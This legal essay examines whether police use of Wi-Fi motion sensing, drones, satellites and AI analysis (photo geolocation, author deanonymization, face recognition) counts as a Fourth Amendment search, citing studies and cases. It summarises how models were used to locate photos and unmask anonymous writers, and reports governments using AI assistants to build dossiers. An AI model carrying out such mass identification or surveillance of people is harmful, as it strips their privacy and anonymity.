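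The government would have a better argument than it had in *Chatrie*, where Justice Kagan relied partly on Google's failure to tell users in its prompt that the government might obtain their data. Under Xfinity's terms, Comcast may disclose motion information "in connection with any law enforcement investigation or proceeding", subject to applicable law, and customers must accept the service agreement before they turn the feature on. SlashGear's *Millions Of Comcast Routers Are Now Wi-Fi Powered Motion Detectors* quotes a narrower statement from Comcast that it may have to disclose the information in response to a subpoena, warrant or other lawful process. The broader wording might allow Comcast to help police without a court order. But neither statement shows that a customer's children, guests or neighbours agreed to anything.

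### Drones with zoom and thermal cameras

In 2025 a basic camera drone cost a few hundred dollars. DJI, the leading manufacturer, introduced a drone with a 7x telephoto lens in 2023 for about $2,200. Drones with thermal cameras, which roof inspectors and rescue teams use, generally cost several thousand dollars. The Federal Aviation Administration had more than 800,000 drones on its register, about 80 times the number of helicopters registered at the time of *Florida v. Riley*.

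Federal rules generally keep drones at or below 400 feet, so a private drone may lawfully fly lower over a garden than the police helicopter did in *Riley*. Under Justice White's test, which depended on whether the flight was legal, police could fly there too. Justice O'Connor would have asked whether private drones regularly fly over other people's gardens at that height. The number of registered drones doesn't show this, because an owner may fly only over parks or building sites.

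Drones are also a poor fit for decisions on naked-eye observation, such as *Ciraolo*. Nobody is on board a drone, so everything police learn from it comes through a camera, even when they don't zoom in. A drone can also hover outside an upstairs window, where no pedestrian could stand. The Alaska Supreme Court's ruling in *McKelvey* would require a warrant if police used a drone's zoom lens to look into a garden hidden from the ground. In *Maxon*, the Michigan Supreme Court left open whether a drone flight was a search.

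A thermal camera on a drone can show that one part of a roof is hotter than the rest, much like the image in *Kyllo*, but it cannot show people behind a wall or ordinary window glass. Whether its use is a search should not depend on whether the officer holds the camera or flies it. A court that treated general public use as a strict condition would have to decide whether to measure public use of drones, of thermal cameras, or only of drones that carry thermal cameras. Drones are common, and thermal cameras that plug into a phone are cheap, but far fewer people own a drone with a thermal camera.

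Trade and security policy can also change what the public owns. In December 2025 the FCC generally stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones because of security concerns, although models it had already approved could stay on sale. If private drone use declined as a result, householders could in theory regain Fourth Amendment protection from police drones.

### Satellites, the Court's own example

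Burger's example of equipment the public lacked, satellite technology, was already becoming outdated when the Court decided *Dow Chemical*. France launched the SPOT 1 satellite in February 1986, three months before the decision, and sold its pictures commercially. Each pixel covered a 10-metre square of ground, so the pictures could show the outline of Dow's plant but not its pipes.

The first commercial satellite with pixels of about one metre followed in 1999. In 2014 the US government allowed companies to sell images with 25-centimetre pixels, and by 2025 several companies were selling images at about 30 centimetres. Anyone can view older images free on a mapping website. Individuals can also buy archive images online for tens of dollars, and can often buy new ones for a few hundred.

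If the EPA bought one of these pictures of Dow's plant today, Dow could no longer rely on Burger's remark. Under a strict availability test, Dow would have lost its protection because satellite companies had gained customers. But the picture would reveal less than the EPA's 1978 photographs did. A 30-centimetre pixel is about 24 times as wide as the half-inch power lines visible in those photographs. The photographs also overlapped, which let viewers perceive depth, as Powell noted in a footnote to his dissent. If availability alone had decided the matter in 1986, the EPA would have needed a warrant for blurry satellite pictures but not for its much sharper aerial ones.

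Burger may have meant only military satellites, as the government's lawyer apparently did. If so, his example still works, because the public cannot order pictures from spy satellites. But a court would then have to compare particular satellites rather than ask whether satellite technology in general is available.

Public availability also differs from public use with satellites. Millions of people look at satellite maps, but few own a satellite and hardly anyone orders a new picture of a neighbour's address. A picture at 30-centimetre resolution could show a greenhouse, a swimming pool or a car in the drive, but not a face or the inside of a room. For a single picture of a garden, the government could also rely on *Ciraolo*, since an officer in a plane could lawfully have seen more.

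Frequent satellite pictures could raise the problem the Fourth Circuit identified in Baltimore, where police could follow people from one image to the next. The company Planet photographs nearly all of the Earth's land every day, but its daily images have pixels about 3 metres across, too coarse to show a person. That may change as satellites improve, and a court applying *Carpenter* would have reason to consider that change even if the pictures were cheap.

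### Applying the test

The table applies both readings of *Kyllo*'s public-use condition to each sensor.

| Sensor | Reaches inside a home? | Commonly owned? | If availability is a strict condition | If availability is one factor | Fact a court would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-wideband wall radar | Yes | No | Search | Search | Whether cheaper radars count as the same device |
| Police Wi-Fi receiver with sensing software | Yes | Receiver yes, identification software no | Depends on how the court defines the device | Probably a search | How many people sense movement in other homes |
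| Zoom drone over a garden | Not unless it looks through an opening | Yes | Probably no search | Uncertain | How often private drones fly there |
| Thermal drone aimed at a house | Reveals heat from inside | Drones yes, thermal drones much less so | Uncertain | Probably a search | Whether people commonly use thermal cameras this way |
| Commercial satellite picture of a garden | No | Few own satellites, but anyone can buy pictures | Probably no search | Probably no search for one picture | Whether buying a picture counts as using the technology |

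The strict version of the test is hardest to defend for Wi-Fi. Police would need a warrant to use a radar that lights a lamp when someone breathes, but they might not need one for a Wi-Fi receiver that could identify the person, because its hardware is ordinary. A court could avoid that result by treating availability as one factor and giving more weight to what police learned about the home.

Police may soon combine these devices, which would make it harder to say whether the public owns the technology. Lumenier advertises that the Cyclops can be mounted on a drone, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory is working on software to help wall radars work despite the vibrations of a hovering drone. The answer would depend on which device a court considered, because drones are common but few private people own a wall radar. Only the radar could detect someone breathing inside.

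## Is AI analysis of openly available material the same as ordinary observation?

Radar and Wi-Fi receivers collect new information about a house. Police can also learn new things from material they already hold, or that anyone can see, by giving it to an AI model. A model may match a face to a name, estimate where someone took a photograph, or name the writer of an anonymous post. The argument that this is ordinary observation has four steps:

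1. Police may look at whatever people expose to the public.
2. Police may use tools that the public commonly has.
3. AI models that recognise faces, locate photographs and link online accounts are tools of that kind.
4. Running such a model on exposed material is therefore not a search.

The best reason to accept the argument is that analysis collects no new data. The thermal imager in *Kyllo* recorded heat that the agents could not otherwise have measured, whereas an officer who downloads a holiday photograph has the same picture before and after a model identifies the beach.

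Officers have also always drawn conclusions from what they see. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu, a student who excels at the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, worked out where a picture of a country road was taken. A red, hip-shaped roof suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees like eucalyptus narrowed it to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. He correctly chose Galicia because the signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal. A detective with this skill would not need a warrant to use it, and neither would a detective who asked Casapu for help. Using software that relies on the same clues seems a small further step.

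A rule against inference would also be hard to apply. Police already use software to translate messages, sort tips and sharpen pictures of license plates. A warrant must be specific, and it is unclear how a magistrate would describe a conclusion that nobody has reached yet.

### Locating photographs

How much the argument would permit depends on what the models can do. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, describes a test on 6,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Anthropic removed close-ups and other pictures whose location nobody could identify, hid the location tags, and gave the models no search tools.

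| Model | Median error | Placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

For comparison, champion GeoGuessr players had a median error of 151 km in an earlier study, though they guessed from street scenes that they could move around in. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved organisations, so the public did not have the best tool. But anyone could use Opus 5, and anyone can download Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Kimi K3 made large mistakes on many pictures but placed about one in six within 1 km of the correct location.

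*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, found similar accuracy in models from other companies. In a test of 4,536 Flickr photographs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24 percent within 1 km of where they were taken, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17 percent. The study also found that specialised location programs had benefited from having other pictures by the same photographers in their reference databases. The leading specialised program, GeoRanker, placed 25 percent within 1 km when its database included those pictures, but only 12 percent with a database of the same size that excluded them.

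The general-purpose models thus did better than software built for the job. This complicates the availability test, because Burger's opinion in *Dow Chemical* treated highly sophisticated equipment and equipment the public lacks as roughly equivalent, while one of the most capable tools here is an ordinary commercial product. But about three-quarters of the answers were off by more than 1 km, so a model's answer would seldom identify a particular house.

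People also reveal where they live in what they write. Anthropic gave six models a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users, from a 2010 collection, and asked where each user lived. The median error was about 20 km for the best model and 26 km for Kimi K3. For 135 users, at least one model guessed within 1 km of home. Of these users, 95 had mentioned a place such as a street or student dormitory, and 17 had revealed their location through slang, local sports teams or transit lines. Anthropic thought the other 23 were mostly lucky guesses.

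### Naming anonymous writers

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single piece of writing and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access and no list of candidates. The most telling test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews.

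The same model identified the user behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, and 69 percent when the user had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It did best in a forum about the programming language C++ (79 percent) and much worse in one about anthropology (13 percent). A correct answer was a username, which does not necessarily reveal the real person behind the account.

Fable 5.2's stated confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. When that confidence was 25 percent or higher, its answers were right 87 percent of the time. Success also depended on how much of a person's writing was probably in the model's training data. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, identified fewer than 2 percent of texts by authors it rated as completely unfamiliar. People who have published little are therefore still fairly safe from this method.

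An investigator can add a web search. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, summarised each user's posts, and had an AI agent search the web for the person. The agent correctly named 226 users (67 percent) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The researchers warn that these users were easier to find than most, since people who link to LinkedIn are not trying to hide.

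They also point out that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, and that only the cost has changed. This supports the comparison with Casapu if police want to identify one person. It also means police could try to identify 100,000 people for a few hundred thousand dollars. At the experiment's error rate, they would get about 7,400 wrong names.

### Matching faces

The general-purpose models that researchers have openly tested seem to be worse than specialised software at recognising faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, found that open models which accept both images and text lagged behind specialised software when the task demanded high precision. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested how well nine open models could tell whether two sets of pictures showed the same person. It reports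 the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects true matches. Guessing would give 50 percent. Four of the general-purpose models had rates between 16 and 34 percent on one benchmark, and all the models did worse on a second. These were small models, so the results do not show how well the leading ones would do.

Specialised software is far better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports an error rate of about one in 1,000 in controlled settings such as passport checks. Accuracy is much lower on surveillance images of people who are not cooperating, the kind police often have.

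The public can buy this kind of software as a service. Geekflare's *Top 13 Face Recognition Search Engines in 2026* lists subscriptions starting at $29.99 a month for PimEyes, which looks for other pictures of a face across the web, and $19.99 for its rival lenso.ai. But searching the web for a face through a paid service is different from recognising strangers as they walk past.

That could change quickly. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reported in June that *WIRED* had found unreleased face-recognition code in the app for Meta's camera glasses. The feature did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was only exploring the technology. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the code was on 50 million phones and that Meta removed it a day after *WIRED*'s discovery.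 If Meta had switched the feature on, recognising strangers in the street might have come into general public use within weeks, as Wi-Fi sensing could through Comcast's routers.

### What does a person expose?

The first premise is sound within limits, since a person walking down a street can't object that an officer saw their face. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), a case about voice recordings, the Supreme Court wrote that no one can reasonably expect that "his face will be a mystery to the world", which is probably the most useful statement in the case law for police who want to use face recognition.

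But people can show their faces in public without revealing their names, as they usually do to strangers on a train. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), accepts that it is easy to photograph people in public, but argues that a face scan extracts a unique identifier and should follow the same rules as fingerprinting. In an ACLU case, a court had ruled that officers cannot take fingerprints during a brief street stop merely because they suspect someone of a crime.

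Face scans are comparable to fingerprints in what police learn, because both connect a person to a file. The comparison is weaker for how police get that information, because an officer taking fingerprints has to hold the person still and touch them, which raises Fourth Amendment problems of its own, while a camera can scan a face from across the street.

An anonymous writer has a better claim than a pedestrian in one respect, because leaving out their name shows an actual expectation of privacy. Showing that the expectation is reasonable is harder, because writers have long risked being recognised by their style. The FBI caught the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, in 1996 after his brother recognised his ideas and phrasing in a manifesto published in newspapers, and no one would call the brother's reading a search.

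The brother, though, was one of very few people who could have done it. Someone who wrote under a pseudonym in 2015 took the risk that a relative might recognise a phrase, not that a product released in 2026 would identify thousands of writers. Deleting the old posts would not undo the exposure, because, as Desai and colleagues note, it does not remove them from models that have already learned from them. It is a stretch to say, in the language of *Katz*, that the writer "knowingly" exposed their identity.

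As with the searchlight in *Lee*, it hardly matters whether a tool is common if what it examines really is exposed, so police could use even a model that only the FBI has. The popularity of chatbots also doesn't expose a person's identity or movements if they weren't already exposed. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise, and much less than it seems to on the second and third.

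### The model, the data and the scale

A court that still wanted to apply the availability test would have to decide separately whether the public has the model, whether it has the data, and whether it could do the analysis on the same scale. The third premise conflates these questions.

Availability is easiest to show for the model itself, but companies can restrict what people use it for. Anthropic has added classifiers (programs that detect certain kinds of requests) to block people from using its models for surveillance. Desai and colleagues, however, found that models rarely refused to name an author. A court would have to ask whether the public can use a model for the same purpose the police did, and the answer may depend on a company policy that changes from month to month.

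The difference between police and public use of AI often lies in the data each can search. Police can compare a face with booking photographs and, in many states, driving-licence photographs. A PimEyes customer cannot search either collection. Similarly, few people can query a city's cameras, even though anyone can ask a chatbot about a picture.

A hypothetical city with 10,000 cameras running all day shows how much scale matters. The cameras would produce 240,000 hours of video a day. One person watching one camera at a time would need 30,000 eight-hour shifts to watch it all. If each employee worked five days a week, the city would need 42,000 of them, more than the New York Police Department has officers. At $30 an hour, labor would cost $7.2 million a day. Having each employee watch ten screens would cut this to 3,000 shifts and $720,000 a day, but they would miss a great deal.

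To follow one woman from her home to a clinic and then to her sister's flat, a human viewer at the first camera would also need to describe her to the viewers at all the others, or the city would need to store the video and have people watch it again. Software that searches stored video for a face or a red coat avoids this work. No city ever had people do all this, so the automated version has no equivalent in ordinary observation.

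Smaller systems raise the same problem. Norfolk's 176 plate readers, if they recorded continuous video, would fill 528 shifts a day.

There is already some evidence of these savings. Anthropic evaluated account-linking using simulated posts from invented protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimated would take a human analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic found similar savings among real users. A religious affairs intelligence office in China had gone from "many teams of analysts" to a single office with an AI assistant. In Mali, one consultant working for the security authorities had built a system that compiled dossiers on people from mobile operators' data.

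Mali's operators do not publish that data, so an equivalent program in the United States would not meet the first premise. The Chinese office is the better example of why scale matters, because the analysis may have been much the same as before and only the number of people needed had changed.

| Police activity | Does the public have the model? | Does it have the data? | Could a private person match the scale? |
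|---|---|---|---|
| Asking where someone took one posted photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asking who wrote one anonymous comment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naming 100,000 anonymous accounts | Yes | Mostly | Only with a lot of money |
| Comparing a face with driving-licence photographs | Similar software | No | No |
| Following a person through 10,000 city cameras | Partly | No | No |

The argument for ordinary observation works well for the first two activities. For the last two, the third premise is simply false.

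The government could answer that software processes nearly all of this video without any officer seeing it and, relying on *Dow Chemical*, that a person whom the software passes over faces only a potential invasion of privacy. But software may also choose whom officers look at. *The Law Can’t Keep Up With Flock’s AI Surveillance* (Bondank-Harmon and Cavedon, 2026) describes a hypothetical woman driving to a peaceful protest in Chicago. A plate reader that can read bumper stickers picks out her pro-immigration slogan and automatically sends an alert. Any officer on the road could have read that sticker, but an officer who had to read every sticker in Chicago would not have got to hers.

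### Inferring what happens inside a home

In *Kyllo*, Stevens argued that the agents had only drawn an inference. Scalia rejected the "novel proposition that inference insulates a search", noting that in *Karo* the police had also only inferred from a beeper's signal that a container was in a house, and the Court had still found a search. But he agreed with Stevens in a footnote that an inference alone is not a search, and in *Kyllo* the search was the measurement of the heat.

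This footnote helps the government whenever police obtained every input lawfully. Suppose a resident posts pictures of her living room, a neighbour posts a video of the street, and the county publishes the building plans. Police use a model to compare them and infer that someone has blacked out the back bedroom. Nobody has measured anything coming from the house, so under *Kyllo* there is probably no search. That seems right, because a patient detective could have compared the same material by eye and reached the same conclusion.

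The line between measuring and inferring is less clear when most of the result comes from the model's analysis. In 2014 Abe Davis and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered speech from silent high-speed video of a crisp packet, filmed through soundproof glass. Nearby speech had made the packet vibrate slightly. Police using this method would obtain the conversation, which *Katz* protected even though the booth was partly glass. A police lawyer could respond that the packet was in plain view and that everything else was inference.

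Scalia's distinction still gives a sensible answer. The camera measured a physical trace of what was happening in the room, just as the imager did, and calling the rest of the process an inference does not change that. The resident's posted pictures are different because she chose to publish them. The Wi-Fi reports used to identify people by their walk are like the footage of the crisp packet. A person needs a neural network to interpret them, but they are still measurements of people moving in a room.

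Old video is a harder case. A city might film a street for traffic purposes, and years later police might run a new model on the recordings that reveals something about the houses in the background. The filming was lawful, so the search, if there was one, took place when police ran the model. Courts sometimes treat examination as a separate step. In *Riley v. California* (2014), lawfully taking a phone did not entitle police to look through it. The analogy is imperfect, because the phone's owner had never exposed its contents to anyone on the street, but the case shows that lawful possession of something doesn't settle how police may analyse it.

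### Court rulings on face recognition

Ferguson (2021), a law professor, separates three police uses of facial recognition: face surveillance, which scans people generally; face identification, which compares one person's picture with a database; and face tracking, which follows a person from camera to camera. Identification is the closest to ordinary observation, since a witness who looks through a book of photographs does the same thing. Tracking most resembles the use of cell-phone location records in *Carpenter*.

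The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology and Law Enforcement* makes a similar distinction. Watching people in public is generally not a search, but after *Carpenter*, using advanced technology for prolonged surveillance of a person may be one.

Judges have mostly discussed combining cameras with AI in passing, while ruling for the police on simpler surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) collects several examples. A federal trial judge in a plate-reader case wrote that linking images to a larger network, or enhancing them with AI, could at some point become too intrusive, and then asked, "But when?" A federal appeals court that allowed pole-camera footage said it might see things differently if police combined such cameras with facial recognition, automated tracking or AI to build a "far more comprehensive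 portrait" of someone's life. These remarks are dicta, but they suggest that some judges would need further argument before accepting that analyzing footage is lawful because the footage itself is. The judges were worried about what police could piece together, and the quoted passages do not mention whether the public has the same software.

Some rulings about face recognition concern probable cause, not whether a search occurred. In *Ohio v. Tolbert*, Cleveland police used a face match to get a warrant for the home of a murder suspect. According to the ACLU of Ohio, which supported the defendant, the police did not tell the judge that they were relying on face recognition. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) adds that the software had returned "multiple photos of multiple people" and that someone had warned the detective that the result was only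 an investigative lead. The trial judge suppressed the evidence from the home, and prosecutors appealed.

The question in *Tolbert* was whether a face recognition match justified entering a house. The trial judge could rule for the defendant on that question without deciding whether running the software was itself a search, so the case does not hold that face recognition needs a warrant.

A more reliable match gives police better grounds for a warrant, but it also reveals more about the person, so obtaining it is more likely to be a search. An officer who argues that a match was too rough to invade anyone's privacy will find it harder to argue that it amounted to probable cause.

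### Buying the data

Police can sometimes buy data that somebody else has collected instead of watching people themselves or demanding records from a company. Castillo's *Eyes Everywhere* describes how US Immigration and Customs Enforcement expanded its use of mobile-phone location databases and social media monitoring after a large increase in its funding in July 2025. The legal argument for such purchases, which applies the availability test to data, is that if anyone may buy a record, the government may too.

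The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercially available data for intelligence purposes. In April 2024 the House passed a bill barring law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

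*Chatrie* leaves room for both sides. Near the start of its opinion, the Supreme Court wrote that police conducted a search when they "gained access" to the location records, which would cover a purchase, but also that police intrude on a protected interest when they "demand" such information, which would exclude one. Google handed over the data because a warrant required it to, so the Court had no reason to choose its words with a willing seller in mind.

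The government's best argument is that the Fourth Amendment binds only the state. If an app company may lawfully sell location records to an advertiser, it is hard to say that the company violates anyone's constitutional rights by voluntarily selling the same records to the police.

But the argument is weaker for purchased location data than for a posted photograph, because the person who carried the phone has not shown the record to the public. A data broker's offer to sell the record doesn't show that the phone's owner has given it up. Kagan reasoned in *Chatrie* that people do not truly share their location with Google in the ordinary sense just by using a service on their phone. The same is true when an app's maker sells the location to a broker, and the phone's owner is even less likely to know about the sale.

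The claim that anyone can buy the data may also be untrue, because a broker may sell only in bulk, or only to businesses and agencies it has approved. Even when individuals can buy location data, few use it to follow their neighbours, so the practice would not meet Judge Kanne's requirement of routine use in *Naperville*. The government's position is much stronger for bank records and similar information, because under *Miller* police could get them without a warrant even if nobody sold them.

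AI makes bulk data purchases more useful because an agency no longer needs enough analysts to read what it buys. This was part of the background to a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US government. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon but not to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes".

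The meaning of that phrase depends heavily on what counts as a search. If buying location records and analyzing them with a model is not a search, the Fourth Amendment doesn't forbid an agency from doing it to millions of people, and a contract that permits every lawful use would allow it unless a statute prohibited it. Anthropic's restriction would then protect people where the Constitution did not. But that protection would be fragile, because an agency could switch to another supplier or download an open model such as Kimi K3.

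### Was it ever a right that surveillance is expensive?

Defenders of the argument can accept nearly everything about scale and still say that it has no constitutional importance. In *Knotts*, the Supreme Court wrote that it had "never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality". Patrol cars, radios and computerised fingerprint files all made police work more efficient, and suspects had no right to a slower investigation. Defenders would say that if one officer may lawfully watch one camera, combining 30,000 such acts does not make them unlawful.

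This argument has some merit. People have no right to keep surveillance expensive, and courts would do harm if they made police prove that each new computer saved no labour. The Supreme Court's figures in *Chatrie* also show that demand for cheap surveillance can grow very fast even when police get warrants, so the lack of a judge's approval is not what made that growth a problem. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020.

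Still, the lack of staff protected people in a way that no law was designed to. Anthropic observes that much of what protects people from this kind of targeting "is not secrecy so much as cost". Lermen and colleagues use an older term, practical obscurity, for the protection people have when facts about them are technically available but too much trouble to collect. The Supreme Court used the same term in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a man's criminal-history summary from reporters even though the events in it were largely public record. It found a vast difference between scattered files and a single compiled summary. The case concerned the Freedom of Information Act, not searches, but it shows that the Court can treat a compilation differently from the individual records in it.

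Alito's opinion in *Jones* brought a similar idea into Fourth Amendment law by finding a search partly because long-term tracking had once been too costly to be common. On that view, people have no right to have surveillance remain costly, but the earlier cost helps show how much privacy they actually had, and could reasonably rely on, before the new method arrived. The camera example is strong evidence of this kind because there was no possible human alternative. One posted photograph is weak evidence, since a detective could always have asked somebody like Casapu.

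The other reply is that legislatures can write different rules for identifying one suspect and for tracking a crowd, whereas a judge often has to decide only whether there was a search. The Congressional Research Service notes that some states and cities already restrict police use of face recognition, and Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 partly because it feared that the Constitution might not protect data held by computer companies.

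But analysis is even harder for the public to notice than a sensor pointed at a wall. An officer can ask a model who wrote a post, or use it to analyse a file the agency has bought, without doing anything the public could see. According to the defence lawyers in *Tolbert*, even the judge who signed the warrant did not know about the analysis.

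## What other rules could decide these cases?

A judge who rejects the availability test needs another rule for deciding whether police have conducted a search, and scholars and Justices have offered at least six. Three invented cases, all without a warrant, show how these rules differ. In the first, an officer on the pavement aims a thermal camera plugged into her phone at the side wall of a house. In the second, an officer flies a consumer drone 200 feet above a fenced back garden and takes a single photograph. In the third, a detective asks an AI system to find every appearance of one woman in a month of video from a city's street cameras.

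### A fixed line at the home

The smallest change would be to keep *Kyllo* and drop the words "general public use". Police would then conduct a search whenever they used any device, however common, to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in. The officer with the phone camera would need a warrant, and officers could apply the rule without knowing how many people own thermal cameras.

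Gardens are harder to decide, because *Kyllo* concerned the inside of a house. Criminal Legal News' *Modern Drone Surveillance* describes a lawsuit over warrantless drone surveillance in which the plaintiff, Meyer, relied on *Kyllo* and *Florida v. Jardines* (2013). In *Jardines*, the Supreme Court found a search because police had taken a drug-sniffing dog onto a porch. Judge Gilliam dismissed Meyer's suit. He thought the two decisions were too general to have clearly established a right against drone surveillance, since neither involved aerial surveillance.

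A broader rule would settle such cases. In *Williamson v. United States*, a defendant asked the Supreme Court to decide whether police conduct a search whenever they take "a purposeful, investigative act directed toward an individual's home and curtilage". The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, supported his petition. This rule would cover the drone, but read literally, it would also cover an officer who stops on the sidewalk to study a front door, so courts would soon need an exception for ordinary observation.

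The main weakness of any rule that protects only the home is that it would not limit the city's cameras, which film streets. *The Fourth Amendment Categorical Imperative*, an essay that predates *Carpenter*, argued that *Katz* had left networked cameras, plate readers and drones in public places free of constitutional limits. Under a home-only rule, that would remain true no matter how much the cameras revealed.

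### Restoring the earlier balance

Kerr (2011) argued in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that judges already adjust the rules, often by instinct, to restore a balance between security and privacy when new tools upset it. He starts from an imaginary "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Police can watch people in public, question witnesses, make arrests on probable cause and enter homes with a warrant. These powers set the initial balance, which is not necessarily ideal. Judges then tighten the rules when a new tool makes evidence much easier to get and loosen them when one helps criminals hide.

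Some of his best evidence concerns the car. Before cars were common, a smuggler generally had to carry contraband in a sack or a slow, fairly open wagon. During Prohibition, bootleggers could lock it in a car and drive off as fast as a train. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let officers search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause. Chief Justice Taft justified the result with history. But the government had argued in its brief that the car disturbed the "proper balance" between public authority and personal liberty, and in a private 1923 letter Taft had called the car "the greatest instrument for promoting immunity of crimes of violence" that he knew of.

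The theory works well for the thermal camera. In Year Zero, an officer had to enter a house to learn how warm it was inside, so a court restores the balance by requiring a warrant for the scan. The theory also gives a court good reason to find a search in the city-camera case, because police could not previously reconstruct a month of someone's past movements. Justice Kagan ended her *Chatrie* opinion by stating the same aim, to keep scientific progress from eroding the Amendment.

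The drone case is less clear. Kerr treats aerial surveillance as a response to a countermeasure. On his account, when a grower builds a fence, the law lets police fly over it and recover roughly the view they had before. That fairly describes an occasional flight in a chartered plane, but a department with a few drones could photograph every garden in a neighbourhood in an afternoon, far more than its officers ever saw over low fences.

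Public use still has a small role in this theory. Kerr distinguishes tools that only the government uses from tools that suspects use too, since criminals may gain as much from a shared technology as the police do. But public use matters only if it changes what suspects can hide. A neighbour's thermal camera does not help anyone conceal a grow lamp, so a court would have no reason to relax the rule as sales rose.

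Slobogin (2011) objected that Kerr's theory does not explain *Kyllo*'s reference to general public use. If Scalia's majority wanted to preserve the privacy of 1791, Slobogin argued, it should have hesitated to let police look into homes with modern devices just because many people had them. The dissenters, with their more modern outlook, should have readily accepted the idea. Instead, Scalia included the phrase and Stevens attacked it. This is a good objection to Kerr's theory as a description of what courts have done, but a weaker one to the theory as advice, since a court that wanted to restore the balance could drop the phrase. Kerr replied in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* and later applied the theory to computers and the internet in his book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, which Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* describes.

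A more serious difficulty is that judges cannot tell from the theory how large a change must be before the rules should move. Kerr reads both opinions in *Kyllo* as attempts to keep the balance. Scalia saw the imager as the start of a major shift, and Stevens saw a modest change that did not yet call for a response. If both sides of a five-to-four decision were applying the same theory, the theory cannot have decided the case. Kerr admits that measuring police power can be a "Herculean task" and does not claim that judges succeed. He also advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled, which leaves lower courts to guess in the meantime.

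### What a private person may lawfully do

*The Positive Law Model of the Fourth Amendment* (Baude and Stern, 2016) proposes that courts ask whether officials had "done something forbidden to private parties" instead of estimating expectations of privacy. A court would look to property law, privacy torts, wiretapping and stalking statutes, and other laws that bind people generally. If a private person in the officer's position could lawfully have gathered the same information in the same way, there would be no search. Otherwise, the officer would presumptively need a warrant.

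Of the rival rules, this model gives public availability the largest role, though the test is whether the use is legal, not how many people own the technology. Whether police could freely use an instrument, rare or popular, would depend on whether private people could lawfully use it the same way. The model therefore answers part of the erosion argument, since strong sales alone would not reduce protection and a legislature or court would have to change the law first.

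In *Dow Chemical*, Chief Justice Burger refused to let trade-secret law set the limits of the Fourth Amendment. Under the positive law model, that law could have decided the case. The judges would have had to ask whether a private photographer who, like the EPA, did not compete with Dow would have broken trade-secret law by taking the same pictures.

The thermal camera and drone cases would be decided differently from state to state. *Regulating Real-world Surveillance* describes how legislators extended one privacy law to "any device" so that it would cover drones. California has a similar law, which makes people liable for offensively using any device to capture someone's private, personal or family activity from outside the property, if they would have had to trespass to capture it without the device. This is close to the rule in *Kyllo*, but it applies to private citizens and has no exception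 for common equipment. Taking a thermal image of someone in the bath would probably violate it. Taking one of a hot garage roof might not, because the image shows nobody doing anything.

Other states have no such law, and *The Illusory Promise of General Property Law* notes that the model typically depends on the private law of the state where the search took place, as it stood at the time. Baude and Stern count this variation as an advantage. It is less attractive when the relevant rule has nothing to do with privacy. For example, police would need a warrant to use an ultra-wideband wall radar because federal radio regulations stop private people from operating one.

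Kerr (2022), in *Katz as Originalism*, gives the example of an officer who sees a car doing 70 in a 40-mile-an-hour zone and drives at 80 to catch up and identify the driver. A private person may not do that, so under the model the chase is a search. A court could make an exception for traffic enforcement, but that would give the police a special privilege, which the model is designed to deny them. Kerr also thinks the model has no plausible connection to the Amendment's original meaning and should stay "in the faculty lounge". Baude had answered an earlier version of the objection about original meaning in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Yes, the Positive Law Model of the Fourth Amendment is Originalist*. He derives the model from founding-era law and remedies, and invites critics to offer a better account of the English cases that inspired the Amendment.

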